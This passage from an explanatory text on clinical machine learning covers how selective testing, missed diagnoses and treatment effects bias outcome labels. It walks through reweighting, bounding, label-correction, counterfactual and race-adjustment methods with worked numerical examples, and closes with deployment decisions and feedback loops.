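Selection affects some performance measures more than others. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model and hid some outcomes in different ways. The table shows what an evaluator would measure using only the remaining outcomes.

| Outcomes the evaluator can see | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | AUC | Calibration |
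|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 75% | 75% | 0.84 | Correct |
| Mostly patients who are hard to classify | 63% | 63% | 0.68 | Correct |
| Mostly patients who are easy to classify | 85% | 85% | 0.91 | Correct |
| Healthy patients twice as often as ill ones | 75% | 61% | 0.84 | Risk seems overestimated |
| Ill patients twice as often as healthy ones | 75% | 86% | 0.84 | Risk seems underestimated |

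Calibration among tested patients is a better guide than sensitivity when testing depends only on recorded features, and a worse one when testing depends on the disease itself. Doctors respond to both the features and the disease, so an auditor can't rely on either measure without a correction. Weighting recovered the correct values in every simulation, but Corbin and colleagues knew the exact probabilities of selection because they had set them.

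### Police stops in New York

Kallus and Zhou tested their theory on records of Stop, Question and Frisk, a programme in which New York police stopped people on suspicion of a crime and sometimes searched them. Police made around 600,000 stops in 2011, and about 90% turned up no evidence of a crime. Kallus and Zhou trained a model on stops for suspected weapon possession to predict when a search would find no weapon. They imagined that police would use the model to decide whom to stop, so the favourable decision was to leave a person alone.

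Selection distorts audits of police-stop data and medical-test data in similar ways, even though a test usually helps the patient and a stop harms an innocent person. If police stop members of one group on weaker grounds, the data contain many innocent people from that group who don't look suspicious. The model easily classifies them as innocent, so its error rate for innocent people in that group looks lower than it would be across the whole city.

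The researchers set thresholds so that the model would target 11% of the innocent people in each racial group in the stop records. They also made a version that met equalized odds, which meant it also missed the same share of people with weapons in each group. They then used weights to estimate how many innocent people each version would target in the whole city.

| Group | Equal opportunity, people stopped | Equal opportunity, city | Equalized odds, people stopped | Equalized odds, city |
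|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% | 14% | 15% |
| Black | 11% | 14% | 14% | 17% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% | 14% | 19% |
| Other | 11% | 16% | 14% | 17% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% | 14% | 22% |

Both versions looked fair in the stop records, but in the city estimates every other group fared worse than white people. The weights were:

*weight = share of city residents with this race and precinct / share of stopped people with this race and precinct*

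The researchers took the city's figures from census survey data and capped the weights at 10. They assumed that people with the same recorded features were equally likely to carry a weapon whether or not police had stopped them. They also assumed that, within each race and precinct, all other features were as common among residents as among people police had stopped. Those features included the officers' 30 possible reasons for suspicion, such as "furtive movement".

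Ordinary residents probably give police fewer reasons for suspicion than the people officers stop. The weights correct for where police stopped people and for the racial mix of the stops, but not for how officers chose individuals on the street. The results illustrate residual unfairness well, but the percentages are rough.

### When doctors act on signs the record lacks

Doctors also decide whom to test by how a patient looks or by a remark that nobody writes down. If these unrecorded signs are related to the disease, weights based on the record can't fully correct the audit. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes such data as missing not at random.

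In this situation, weighting can make an estimate worse. Suppose 1,000 patients in B have subtle signs, 100 of them are ill, and doctors test 300. If the doctors choose at random, they find about 30 ill patients. If they choose those who look unwell, they might find 60. The hospital still calculates a testing probability of 30%, so it counts those 60 patients as 200, although only 100 are ill.

| Estimate of sensitivity in B | Calculation | Result |
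|---|---|---|
| True | 100 / 200 | 50% |
| Unweighted | 90 / 150 | 60% |
| Weighted | 100 / 300 | 33% |

If doctors instead mostly tested worried but healthy people who asked for a test, the weighted estimate would be too high.

In the simulations of *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, weights based on the ECG alone didn't help, but weights that also used the doctors' hidden information raised the AUC among untested patients from 0.38 to 0.64. A hospital could get closer to this result by recording why doctors order each test.

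#### Making the testing probability known

A hospital can avoid the problem by deciding at random whether to run some tests, because it then knows the probability of testing. Corbin and colleagues studied this for models that predict the results of three common blood tests. They used 60,000 past tests of each kind from Stanford's hospitals and clinics and simulated alerts telling doctors not to order a test if its result was predictable.

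When doctors follow such alerts, only the less predictable tests go ahead. The model's AUC on those tests was up to 20% lower than its real AUC, so a hospital might withdraw a tool that was working well. The researchers' solution was to withhold a random share of the alerts, such as 5%, and give each test whose alert was withheld a weight of 1/0.05, or 20. The weighted AUC matched the real one in all the simulations, though it became less precise as the share of withheld alerts shrank.

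This approach requires no assumption about doctors' unrecorded reasons, but it covers only tests that a doctor was about to order. To learn about patients whom doctors never thought of testing, the hospital would have to offer tests to a random sample of them.

#### Limiting the hidden difference

Without random testing, an auditor can assume that untested patients differ from similar tested patients by no more than a certain amount. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, developed methods for calculating the range of values that sensitivity and other measures could take under that assumption.

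Suppose doctors tested 300 of B's 1,000 patients with subtle signs and found that 10% of them were ill. If outcomes are missing at random, 10% of the 700 untested patients are ill too. If the auditor assumes only that between 5% and 15% of the untested patients are ill, that is 35 to 105 patients. If there are still 100 ill patients with overt signs, sensitivity in B is between 43% and 61%, below A's 75%.

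The auditor can also ask how large the hidden difference would have to be to remove the gap. For sensitivity in B to reach 75%, only about 0.5% of the untested patients could be ill, compared with 10% of the tested ones. Rambachan and colleagues call the required difference the breakdown level. If a difference that large is implausible, as it probably is here, the finding of a gap is fairly secure. They applied the method to an Australian bank's loans and discuss medical tests as another possible use.

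Later health problems among untested patients can help to set the limits, and so can differences between doctors if patients are assigned to doctors at random. Suppose one doctor tests 600 of 1,000 patients with subtle signs and finds 80 who are ill, while a colleague tests 300 of 1,000 similar patients and finds 30. The colleague has probably missed at least 50 patients who are ill.

Byun and colleagues used related limits to study the COVID-19 drug Paxlovid. For example, if 90 of 100 patients would die without treatment and 50 receive it, at least 40 of those 50 would otherwise have died. COVID-19 deaths were too rare for this argument to be informative, so the researchers also had to limit the influence of unrecorded factors.

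The analysis compared patients with the same recorded features who would and would not die without treatment. If the two groups' probabilities of treatment differed by a factor of at most 1.11, Black patients who needed the drug received it less often than white patients who needed it. The 1.11 limit is narrow. Having diabetes changed the probability of treatment by a factor of up to 1.09, and a doctor's impression of how ill someone is could easily matter more than diabetes.

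#### Using the known frequency of a disease

Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2023), in *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing*, used outside knowledge to estimate the risk of untested patients. They studied breast cancer in 54,746 women aged 45 or under in UK Biobank. Over ten years, 51% of the women had a mammogram, and doctors diagnosed cancer in 3% of those who had one. Published statistics suggested an overall rate of 2%, which allows a rough calculation for the others:

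*risk without a mammogram ≈ (2% − 51% × 3%) / 49% ≈ 1%*

Women without a mammogram therefore had about a third of the risk of those with one. The researchers built this overall rate into a model in which both testing and cancer could depend on unrecorded factors. They also assumed that some features, such as a previous biopsy, affect testing only through a woman's risk. Without the overall rate, the model wrongly estimated that risk rises and then falls with age, because the few younger women who had mammograms were at unusually high risk.

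To check the model, the researchers looked at women without a mammogram who came back for a later visit. Doctors had diagnosed cancer in 4.1% of the fifth with the highest predicted risk and 1.6% of the fifth with the lowest. This is encouraging, but women who come back may differ from those who don't. In the model, Black and Asian women also appeared to have had fewer mammograms than their risk called for, but the data included too few of them to be sure.

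A hospital can't tell from a single overall rate how many cases doctors miss in each group. It would need a reliable rate for each group, but official rates may depend on the same unequal diagnoses.

### Observed outcomes that are wrong

Reweighting works best for a disease that a reliable test can confirm, at a hospital that records which patients doctors tested and why. It corrects for missing outcomes but assumes that the observed ones are right, so it doesn't address much of the label bias in medicine.

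The care-management model predicted cost, and every patient in the data had a recorded cost, so all the weights would have been 1 and reweighting would have changed nothing. Weighting for blood tests would not have corrected the US kidney diagnoses either, because all the women in that study had been tested and many still had no diagnosis.

If the test is less accurate in one group, weighting carries the error over to the untested patients. Suppose the test in the example detects only half of B's ill patients with subtle signs. Doctors would then find 15 of them instead of 30, and weighting would scale these up to 50 instead of 100. Weighted sensitivity in B would be 67%, but the true figure is 50%.

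Weights also can't undo the effects of poor treatment, because the deaths that late treatment caused are correctly recorded.

Treatment decisions can also make an outcome impossible to observe. After a cardiac arrest, doctors may withdraw life support from patients whom they don't expect to recover, and nobody can know whether those patients would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) treats this as a selective-labels problem and uses experts' judgements of what would have happened. Weighting would need similar patients whose treatment continued, and for some kinds of patient there may be none. Expert judgements can supply labels for these patients, but the experts may share the expectations that led doctors to withdraw life support.

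## Correcting labels that care recorded wrongly

A developer who can't get better labels may try to correct the existing ones. Because the records alone don't show which labels are wrong, every correction needs an assumption about how the errors arose. If that assumption is wrong, the correction can make the labels worse.

### Reweighting towards labels assumed to be fair

One approach is to assume that the true labels would meet a fairness criterion, such as equal rates of disease in every group. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, also assume that whoever recorded the labels tried to be accurate but was biased. In mathematical terms, the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as a given amount of bias allows. For the criterion of equal rates, this leads to a simple relation:

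*true odds of disease = recorded odds × a constant for the patient's group*

(The odds are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease.) The developer doesn't know the constants, so the method searches for them:

1. Train a model on the recorded labels, with equal weights for all patients.
2. Compare the share of patients it predicts to be ill in each group with the share overall.
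3. If a group's share is too low, give its positive labels more weight and its negative labels less.
4. Retrain the model, and repeat until the shares match.

The labels themselves stay the same. Jiang and Nachum consider this an advantage because the law may treat altered labels as falsified data.

They tested the method on five public datasets, none of them clinical, using four fairness criteria. In 15 of the 20 comparisons, it came closer to meeting the criterion than the alternatives did. On data about crime in US communities, the error rate rose from 12% to 30% when the criterion was equal selection rates. But these error rates measure disagreement with the recorded labels, so they don't show whether the new model predicted the truth better or worse.

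A test on images of handwritten digits did include the true labels. The researchers changed 20% of the training labels to "2". A model trained on these labels was 88.2% accurate, compared with 96.2% for the reweighted model and 97.9% for a model trained on the true labels. However, the reweighting used a figure the researchers supplied, that 10% of the digits should be 2s. A hospital rarely has such a reliable figure for each group of patients.

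The method also assumes a particular pattern of errors. Suppose doctors miss a random 40% of cases in a group, and the developer chooses a constant of about 1.83, which is correct for patients whose true risk is 20%.

| True risk | Recorded risk | Corrected risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12% | 20% |
| 50% | 30% | 44% |
| 80% | 48% | 63% |

The correction is too small for the patients at highest risk, because missing a fixed share of cases lowers their recorded odds by a larger factor than it lowers other patients' odds.

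Assuming equal rates of disease can do more damage when the true rates differ. Transthyretin amyloidosis, for example, was about five times as common among Black patients in the cohort described earlier. A developer who reweighted the data until both groups had the same rate would remove a real difference in risk.

### When a fairness constraint recovers the best model

A developer can sometimes overcome label bias without estimating its size. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that training a model under an equal opportunity constraint can produce the best model for the true outcome, even if the labels for one group are badly biased.

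Suppose group A has 3,000 patients and group B has 1,000. Half of each group has signs of a disease. Of the patients with signs, 80% have the disease, compared with 20% of those without. Doctors diagnose every case in A but only a random 40% of cases in B.

| | A, signs | A, no signs | B, signs | B, no signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,500 | 1,500 | 500 | 500 |
| Ill | 1,200 | 300 | 400 | 100 |
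| Diagnosed | 1,200 | 300 | 160 | 40 |

Flagging everyone with signs makes the fewest errors on the true outcome. But a model trained on the diagnoses would flag nobody in B, because only 32% of B's patients with signs have been diagnosed.

Suppose the developer requires equal sensitivity in both groups, measured on the recorded diagnoses. Blum and Stangl prove that, in their setting, one of three rules then makes the fewest errors on those records.

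| Rule for both groups | Measured sensitivity | Errors in A | Errors in B | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag patients with signs | 80% | 600 | 380 | 980 |
| Flag nobody | 0% | 1,500 | 200 | 1,700 |
| Flag everyone | 100% | 1,500 | 800 | 2,300 |

Flagging nobody in B would now mean flagging nobody in A, which would cause too many errors in A. The developer therefore uses the correct labels in A to find the right rule for B.

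This works only if A has enough patients. If A had 1,000 patients and B had 3,000, flagging patients with signs would produce 1,340 errors when measured against the records, and flagging nobody would produce 1,100. The constrained model would therefore flag nobody and miss every ill patient in both groups.

When the only fault is missed diagnoses in B, the condition for success is:

*(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0*

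Here *r* is B's share of all patients, *η* is the best rule's error rate on the true outcome, and *ν* is the share of B's cases that doctors miss. In the original example, these are 0.25, 0.2 and 0.6, so the expression equals 0.36. If B makes up at most a quarter of patients and the best rule is wrong for fewer than a third of all patients, the constraint works as long as doctors record some of B's cases. In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) showed that the full set of conditions is both necessary and sufficient. They also extended the result to cases where the best rule's error rate varies between patients.

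Equalized odds, which also requires equal false positive rates, would rule out the best model in this example. That model flags patients with signs, and its actual false positive rate is 20% in both groups. But its measured rate in group B is 42.5%, because many of the patients counted as false positives are undiagnosed cases.

Blum and Stangl also studied a simpler correction, which gives B's positive labels more weight until the ratio of positive to negative labels matches A's. In the example, each diagnosis in B would count four times, and a model trained on the weighted data would correctly flag B's patients with signs. But this correction can fail if healthy patients are missing from the data too. Suppose B has 300 ill and 900 healthy people, doctors label half of the ill people as healthy, and two-thirds of the healthy people never enter the database. The data then contain 150 positive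 labels among 600 people, or 25%. This is the same as the true rate, so the correction changes nothing, even though half of the ill people are mislabeled.

#### Why this doesn't contradict residual unfairness

Kallus and Zhou showed that equalizing sensitivity on selectively observed data can create unfairness in the population served. Blum and Stangl, who made different assumptions about which cases are missing, showed that equalizing sensitivity can recover the best model.

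In Blum and Stangl's setting, every ill patient in B is equally likely to be missing or mislabelled, whatever their signs. The recorded cases are then a random sample of all cases in B, so measured sensitivity equals true sensitivity. In Kallus and Zhou's notation, Δ is zero in both groups. Kallus and Zhou's setting differs because selection changes the mix of recorded cases. For example, if doctors mostly test the patients in B who have overt signs, measured sensitivity in B is too high.

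If the errors within B are random, there is no residual unfairness, but recovering the best model also requires that model to be fair itself. Blum and Stangl ensure this by assuming that the best rule flags the same share of both groups and has the same error rate in each, so illness is equally common in both groups. If instead only 20% of B's patients had signs, flagging patients with signs would find 80% of cases in A and 50% in B, even with perfect records. An equal opportunity constraint would then exclude the best rule.

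Real records often violate these conditions. For example, doctors missed kidney disease more often in patients with milder disease, so the errors were not random within each group. The theorem also assumes that a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad, so the best rule flags only people who are more likely ill than not. Clinicians often act at much lower risks, such as the 2% at which UTICalc recommends a urine sample. The theorem is a good reason to consider equal opportunity when errors seem random within each group, but it doesn't justify applying the constraint to every biased dataset.

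### Filling in missed diagnoses

Methods designed for medical records can use information beyond the labels, such as which patients had a test and how advanced their disease was at diagnosis.

#### Estimating the results of missing tests

Chang and Wiens developed a method called Disparate Censorship Expectation-Maximization (DCEM) for data that count untested patients as healthy. It relies on the earlier causal graph of undertesting, including the assumptions that the recorded features cover every cause of the disease and that tests are accurate. The method has five steps:

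1. Train a disease model on tested patients only.
2. Train a second model to estimate each patient's probability of being tested, given their features and group.
3. Use the test result as the label for tested patients, and the disease model's predicted risk as the label for untested patients.
4. Retrain the disease model on all patients.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the predictions settle.

In step 4, the model minimises the following quantity, added up over all patients:

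*error(filled-in label, prediction) + filled-in label × error(recorded label, prediction × probability of testing)*

The second part is a penalty that lowers the predictions for untested patients, especially those whom doctors would usually test. Suppose an untested patient has a filled-in label of 40%. The best new prediction for this patient alone is about 39% if the probability of testing was 10%, and about 30% if it was 90%.

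Under the method's assumptions, untested patients are as likely to be ill as tested patients with the same features. The penalty is meant to offset label bias, which makes predictions for a group that doctors test often too high relative to those for a group they test less.

Chang and Wiens first evaluated DCEM on simulated patients. In one setting, doctors tested a quarter of all patients, and one group had half as much disease as the other but was twice as likely to be tested. The researchers repeated the simulation with different relations between the features and the disease. DCEM had a median AUC of 0.787, compared with 0.657 for a model that counted untested patients as healthy. A model trained only on tested patients had a slightly higher median than DCEM, 0.815, but its worst result was 0.623, compared with 0.768 for DCEM.

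They then used records of 5,301 Black and white intensive care patients to predict which patients would develop sepsis within eight hours after an initial three-hour observation period. About 90% of these patients had had a blood culture, so the researchers treated the recorded outcomes as true. They simulated undertesting by hiding some of these outcomes, using rules based on a clinical score for suspected sepsis.

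In the main comparison, DCEM had a median AUC of 0.620, compared with 0.593 for the best alternative and 0.633 for a model trained on all the true outcomes. DCEM recovered most of the accuracy lost to the hidden outcomes, although no model predicted sepsis well.

The results for fairness were less clear. The researchers measured the gap between the two groups as the area between their ROC curves, which show a model's sensitivity at every false positive rate. An area of 0 means the groups have the same curve. DCEM's median gap was 0.105, and three of the eight alternatives had smaller gaps, from 0.070 to 0.088. One of these three had an AUC of only 0.342, so its smaller gap had little value.

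In the simulations, no method reduced bias well when doctors tested very few patients, and a model trained only on tested patients was good enough when they tested many. DCEM also lost its fairness advantage when the group that doctors tested less also had less disease. If doctors act on signs that aren't in the records, the filled-in outcomes can be wrong in the same way as the weights in the previous section.

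#### Using the stage at diagnosis

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues use the stage of disease at diagnosis to estimate how many cases doctors have yet to find. Their method is for diseases that get worse without treatment. It uses a hidden Markov model, which describes how people move between states that nobody observes directly. The states are no disease, early disease and late disease, and the data are the test results in each period.

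Suppose doctors test 10% of people with early disease in each period in one group and 5% in another, and 10% of those who remain undiagnosed progress to late disease. Doctors will eventually find about 53% of cases at the early stage in the first group and 34% in the second. The model reverses this reasoning, inferring different testing rates from the stages at which doctors found the disease. The method works as follows:

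1. Divide each person's follow-up into periods, and record whether they had no test, a negative test, or a diagnosis of early or late disease.
2. Find the rates of onset, progression and testing that make these records most likely.
3. Calculate each undiagnosed person's probability of a diagnosis by the end of follow-up if doctors had tested them as often as a well-monitored reference group.
4. Use these probabilities to fill in new outcomes for undiagnosed people outside the reference group, and keep all existing diagnoses.
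5. Train an ordinary prediction model on the new outcomes.

The corrected model predicts the chance that a patient would be diagnosed if tested at the reference group's rate. This can still be lower than the patient's chance of having the disease, because doctors miss some cases in the reference group too.

The researchers used the observed-to-expected ratio, which is the number of diagnoses in the validation data divided by the number the model predicts. In simulations where every assumption held, the ratio in the underdiagnosed group was 1.34 without the correction and 1.02 with it. Leaving group membership out of the model only lowered the ratio to 1.30.

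| Simulation | Corrected ratio in the underdiagnosed group |
|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 1.02 |
| Tests miss 10% of early and 5% of late cases | 1.20 |
| Disease progresses faster in the underdiagnosed group | 0.90 |
| Undiagnosed cases exist at the start | 1.01 |

When disease progressed faster in the underdiagnosed group, the method wrongly counted some of that faster progression as undertesting, and the corrected model predicted too many cases.

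The researchers then applied the method to 123,460 UK Biobank participants to predict a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease within five years. People with diabetes had 10.4 times the odds of a urine test in any six-month period compared with people without it. The odds were 2.8 times as high for people with high blood pressure as for those without it, and about 31% lower for women than for men. The reference was a white man with diabetes, high blood pressure and cardiovascular disease who didn't live in one of the most deprived areas.

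Among people without diabetes, the observed-to-expected ratio was 1.55 for the ordinary model and 1.01 for the corrected one. The difference mainly reflects a correction for testing driven by diabetes. The method also adjusted for sex, ethnicity and deprivation, but these had much smaller effects on testing. Non-white participants had 1.49 times the odds of a test, so treating them as white, the reference group, had the odd effect of lowering their assumed testing rate. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues suggest that developers could leave ethnicity and deprivation out of the adjustment.

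The "observed" diagnoses in these ratios include outcomes that the hidden Markov model filled in. The ratio of 1.01 therefore shows that the final model learned the filled-in outcomes, but not that they were right. The hidden Markov model estimated that early disease takes about four years to become late disease, and that doctors had diagnosed 58% of cases by the end of follow-up. Both estimates roughly agree with earlier research, which gives the filled-in outcomes some indirect support. Testing a random sample of undiagnosed participants would be a stronger check.

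The method counts stage 3 as late disease. It assumes that doctors test everyone with late disease at the same rate and that a positive test leads to a diagnosis. It would probably work less well on the US kidney data, in which women had fewer diagnoses even though every patient had had blood tests.

### Outcomes that depend on treatment

Late treatment can raise a group's recorded risk, as in the earlier cancer example, and effective treatment can lower it. Suppose patients in groups A and B have the same 20% risk of stroke and a drug halves that risk. Doctors give the drug to 80% of patients in A and 20% in B.

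*Recorded risk in A = 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12%*

*Recorded risk in B = 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 20% = 18%*

If a hospital used these risks to decide who needs the drug, it might withhold it from patients in A, whose risk looks low because most of them took it. The hospital needs to know the risk without the drug, which is 20% in both groups.

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, recommend predicting the outcome under one fixed treatment, often no treatment. In this example, the developer would train the model only on patients who didn't take the drug. This requires three assumptions:

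- One patient's treatment doesn't affect another patient's outcome.
- Every kind of patient has some chance of receiving the fixed treatment.
- The records include everything that affects both the treatment decision and the outcome.

Developers can't test the last assumption with the data they have. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients in A would have a stroke without the drug. Doctors treat 800 patients, including 190 of those 200, because they notice warning signs that nobody records. Only 10 of the 200 untreated patients have a stroke, and the model predicts a risk of 5% instead of 20%.

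The developer must also evaluate the model against untreated outcomes, which are unknown for the treated patients. Coston and colleagues use a "doubly robust" estimate. For treated patients, it is the risk predicted by a model trained on untreated patients. For untreated patients, it adds a correction:

*predicted risk + (actual outcome − predicted risk) / probability of no treatment*

Averaged over many patients, the estimate is right if either the risk model or the model of treatment decisions is right.

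They tested this approach on more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania. The "treatment" was an investigation, and the outcome was another referral within six months. The ordinary model scored better on a standard evaluation, but the new model, which predicted the risk if no investigation took place, scored better on the doubly robust evaluation. They also checked cases in which social workers later placed a child outside the home. If staff investigated the half of calls with the highest scores, the ordinary model would miss nearly 50% of these cases and the new model would miss 27%.

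The new model seemed poorly calibrated by race in the standard evaluation but was well calibrated for both Black and white families in the doubly robust evaluation. The results differed because staff investigated more calls about Black families, and the investigations lowered the risk of another referral. Coston and colleagues also found that correcting a model to be fair on recorded outcomes can make it less fair on outcomes under the fixed treatment.

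These results come from child welfare, so they don't show how well the method works in a hospital. The method also assumes that the recorded outcome is accurate, but another referral is a biased label if neighbours or teachers report some families more readily than others.

#### When treatment changes the errors

Treatment can also change how often the label is wrong. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed the use of cost as a proxy for medical need in the care management programme. Among patients without high need, cost wrongly indicated high need for 37% overall but 64% of those in the programme. Among patients with high need, cost missed 38% overall but 13% of those in the programme. The likely reason is that closer supervision raised the cost of care. Because so few patients were in the programme, this hardly affects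 the overall findings of the 2019 study, but it would matter more for a common treatment.

Guerdan and colleagues developed a method that corrects for both treatment and label errors. For patients who receive a given treatment, let *α* be the share of healthy patients with a false positive label and *β* the share of ill patients with a false negative label. Then:

*true risk = (recorded risk − α) / (1 − α − β)*

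If 2% of patients without the outcome are recorded as having it (*α*) and 40% of patients with the outcome are recorded as not having it (*β*), a recorded risk of 13.6% means a true risk of 20%. The method applies this correction during training and weights patients to adjust for how doctors chose whom to treat.

The researchers tested it on simulated data in which 40% of the positive outcomes without treatment had a negative label. They measured how accurately each model predicted the true outcome without treatment.

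| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Recorded labels, ignoring treatment | 54% |
| Recorded labels, accounting for treatment | 51% |
| True labels, ignoring treatment | 62% |
| Both corrections, with estimated error rates | 69% |
| Both corrections, with known error rates | 74% |
| True outcomes without treatment | 77% |

Correcting only one problem left much of the error in place. Accounting for treatment without correcting the labels gave the worst result in the table.

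In practice, a developer has to estimate *α* and *β* from outside knowledge, using what Guerdan and colleagues call anchor assumptions. If some patients are certain not to have the disease, their recorded risk equals *α*. If others are certain to have it, their recorded risk equals 1 − *β*. A reliable overall rate of disease can replace either assumption.

A wrong anchor can make the correction inaccurate. If the patients at highest risk have a true risk of 85% and doctors miss 20% of cases, their recorded risk is 68%. A developer who assumes that these patients are certain to be ill would conclude that doctors miss 32% of cases.

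Researchers tested a method for correcting wrong labels on data from an Oregon lottery that gave people the chance to enrol in public health insurance. They deliberately altered some of the labels for new chronic conditions among 12,994 people. When the error rates were known, the method estimated the lottery's effect about as well as a model trained on the original labels. It also did well when the researchers used the overall disease rate and assumed that some people had no risk. But it did poorly when they assumed that some people were certain to develop a condition, because the highest predicted risks were only 81% to 85%.

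The method also assumes that error rates are the same for everyone who receives a given treatment. Label bias means these rates differ between groups, so a developer would need separate anchors for each. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that equal error rates are unrealistic for the cost data, and suggest combining their method with existing corrections for errors that vary by group.

### Race as a correction for unequal records

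Some developers use a patient's race to correct for records that are less accurate in one group. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied a model of colorectal cancer risk whose family history data varied in quality by race. Adding race to the model improved its predictions and raised the share of Black participants in the high-risk group.

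In a simplified example, 20% of people in each of two equally sized groups have a family history of a disease, which raises their risk from 4% to 8%. The records include every family history in group A but only a quarter of those in group B. People in A with no recorded history have a risk of 4.0%. In B, the average risk for people with no recorded history is 4.6%, because some of them do have a family history. A model that ignores group membership predicts 4.3% for people with no recorded history in either group. If a hospital offers screening to patients with a predicted risk above 4.5%, B's patients with no recorded history qualify only if the model includes their group.

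In this example, the error is in a feature and the label is correct. If the label is biased, adding race can build that bias into the predictions, as the earlier analysis of biased proxies showed. A label of diagnosed colorectal cancer could have this problem if doctors screen Black patients less and so find fewer of their cancers. Adjusting for race would then raise Black patients' predicted risk too little, or could even lower it.

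The best-known argument for removing race comes from kidney medicine. Doctors estimate how well the kidneys filter blood from the level of creatinine, a waste product. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* explains that the race adjustment raised this estimate by about 16% for Black patients, on the theory that they have more muscle and therefore more creatinine. Doctors may diagnose chronic kidney disease when the estimate is below 60, but the adjustment raised a Black patient's estimate of 55 to about 64. This delayed diagnoses and made Black patients wait longer to become eligible for a transplant.

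The cancer model learned from outcomes how much to adjust its predictions for race, and the adjustment put more Black participants in the high-risk group. The kidney adjustment instead applied a fixed factor based on a disputed theory about Black patients' bodies, which made them look healthier than the unadjusted test did. Neither case shows that race should always be in a model or always be left out.

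Many clinical algorithms still adjusted for race when Zink and colleagues published their study in August 2024. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, several medical specialties are now re-examining these adjustments, including those in kidney and lung function tests and childbirth risk calculators.

The 2022 version of UTICalc had already replaced race with facts about the individual child, which may often be better than adjusting for race. In the cancer example, including group membership raises the predicted risk for everyone in B with no recorded family history, including the majority who really have none. Asking patients about their relatives would show which of them are at higher risk. If a hospital can't collect that information, it should compare versions of the model with and without race, using an outcome it has measured equally well in both groups.

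## Deciding on use, reporting and monitoring

Corrections rarely remove all the bias from a label, so a hospital has to decide what it can safely use a model for, based on what a high score leads to. As in the earlier cancer example, a high predicted risk of death that stems from late treatment can get patients extra follow-up or prevent them from having an operation. It can also prevent them from getting the last intensive care bed if the hospital gives the bed to whoever is most likely to survive.

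| Group's score, compared with how ill its patients are | If a high score brings help | If a high score costs help |
|---|---|---|
| Too high | Patients get more attention, and perhaps needless tests | Patients lose a bed or an operation |
| Too low | Patients miss tests or support | Patients may get a burdensome treatment that has little chance of working |

The cost model from the 2019 study belongs in the bottom left cell, because it underestimated Black patients' need and a high score led to extra care. Some uses don't fit neatly into either column. For example, a high score for suspected child abuse can lead to support for the family or to an investigation, and the hospital may not control which.

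### Whether to use, restrict, retrain or refuse a model

A hospital can work through the decision in five steps:

1. Write down what staff will do at each score, and whom a wrong score would harm.
2. Trace how the label arose, and work out in which direction it is likely to be wrong for each group.
3. Collect outside evidence about the label, and set in advance the largest gap between groups that the hospital will accept.
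4. Compare the model with current practice. If the hospital refuses the model, doctors will go on deciding as they do now, and their decisions may be just as biased.
5. Choose one of the options in the table.

| Option | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Use | Outside evidence shows that any gap is within the limit for this decision |
| Restrict | The errors do harm only in some uses, or only at some hospitals |
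| Retrain | The records contain a better label for enough patients in every group |
| Refuse | A wrong score could deny patients effective care, and the hospital has neither a better label nor evidence that the gap is small |

The network that trained a model on kidney diagnoses to decide who gets a urine test first should not use it to rank patients, because a low score delays a useful test and the records miss a larger share of women's cases than of men's. The network could retrain the model on blood results, then check it on patients who have had too few blood tests. In the meantime, it could offer the urine test to everyone whose two blood results already meet the definition of the disease, which requires no model.

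A model can still harm patients when its use is restricted. A hospital might let doctors refer patients as before and use the model only to add patients the doctors overlooked. If the clinic is full, each patient the model adds makes someone else wait longer. A model that mostly adds patients from group A would then delay care for patients in group B.

### How a model changes its own future data

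Once a hospital acts on a model's scores, they affect the next set of records. In the earlier example, groups A and B each had 1,000 patients, 200 of them ill, and doctors diagnosed 180 in A and 120 in B. Suppose a model learns little from these records except that A has more diagnosed disease. The hospital flags everyone in A for a test. Doctors see the low scores in B and order fewer tests there, so they find only 60 of the 200 cases among B's next 1,000 patients.

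| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases in A | 180 | 200 |
| Recorded cases in B | 120 | 60 |
| Measured sensitivity of flagging everyone in A | 180 / 300 = 60% | 200 / 260 = 77% |
| True sensitivity of flagging everyone in A | 200 / 400 = 50% | 200 / 400 = 50% |

The model appears to have improved because doctors now miss more of the cases that it also misses. If the developer retrains it on the new records, it will predict a risk of 20% in A and 6% in B, although both groups are as ill as before.

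In this example, the score affects only which cases reach the record. When a score decides who gets treatment, it can also change what happens to the patient. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital might offer ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. If a model puts patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant below 10%, they don't get ECMO, and their survival may worsen. ECMO might later improve enough to save some of them, but the hospital would not find out because it no longer gives these patients ECMO.

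A prediction can also prevent learning without changing the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that make an outcome happen from those that change only how it happens. For instance, a patient who would have died anyway may die because doctors withdrew life support after a poor prognosis. This patient's record looks the same as that of a patient who could have recovered.

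#### Why good accuracy after deployment is no reassurance

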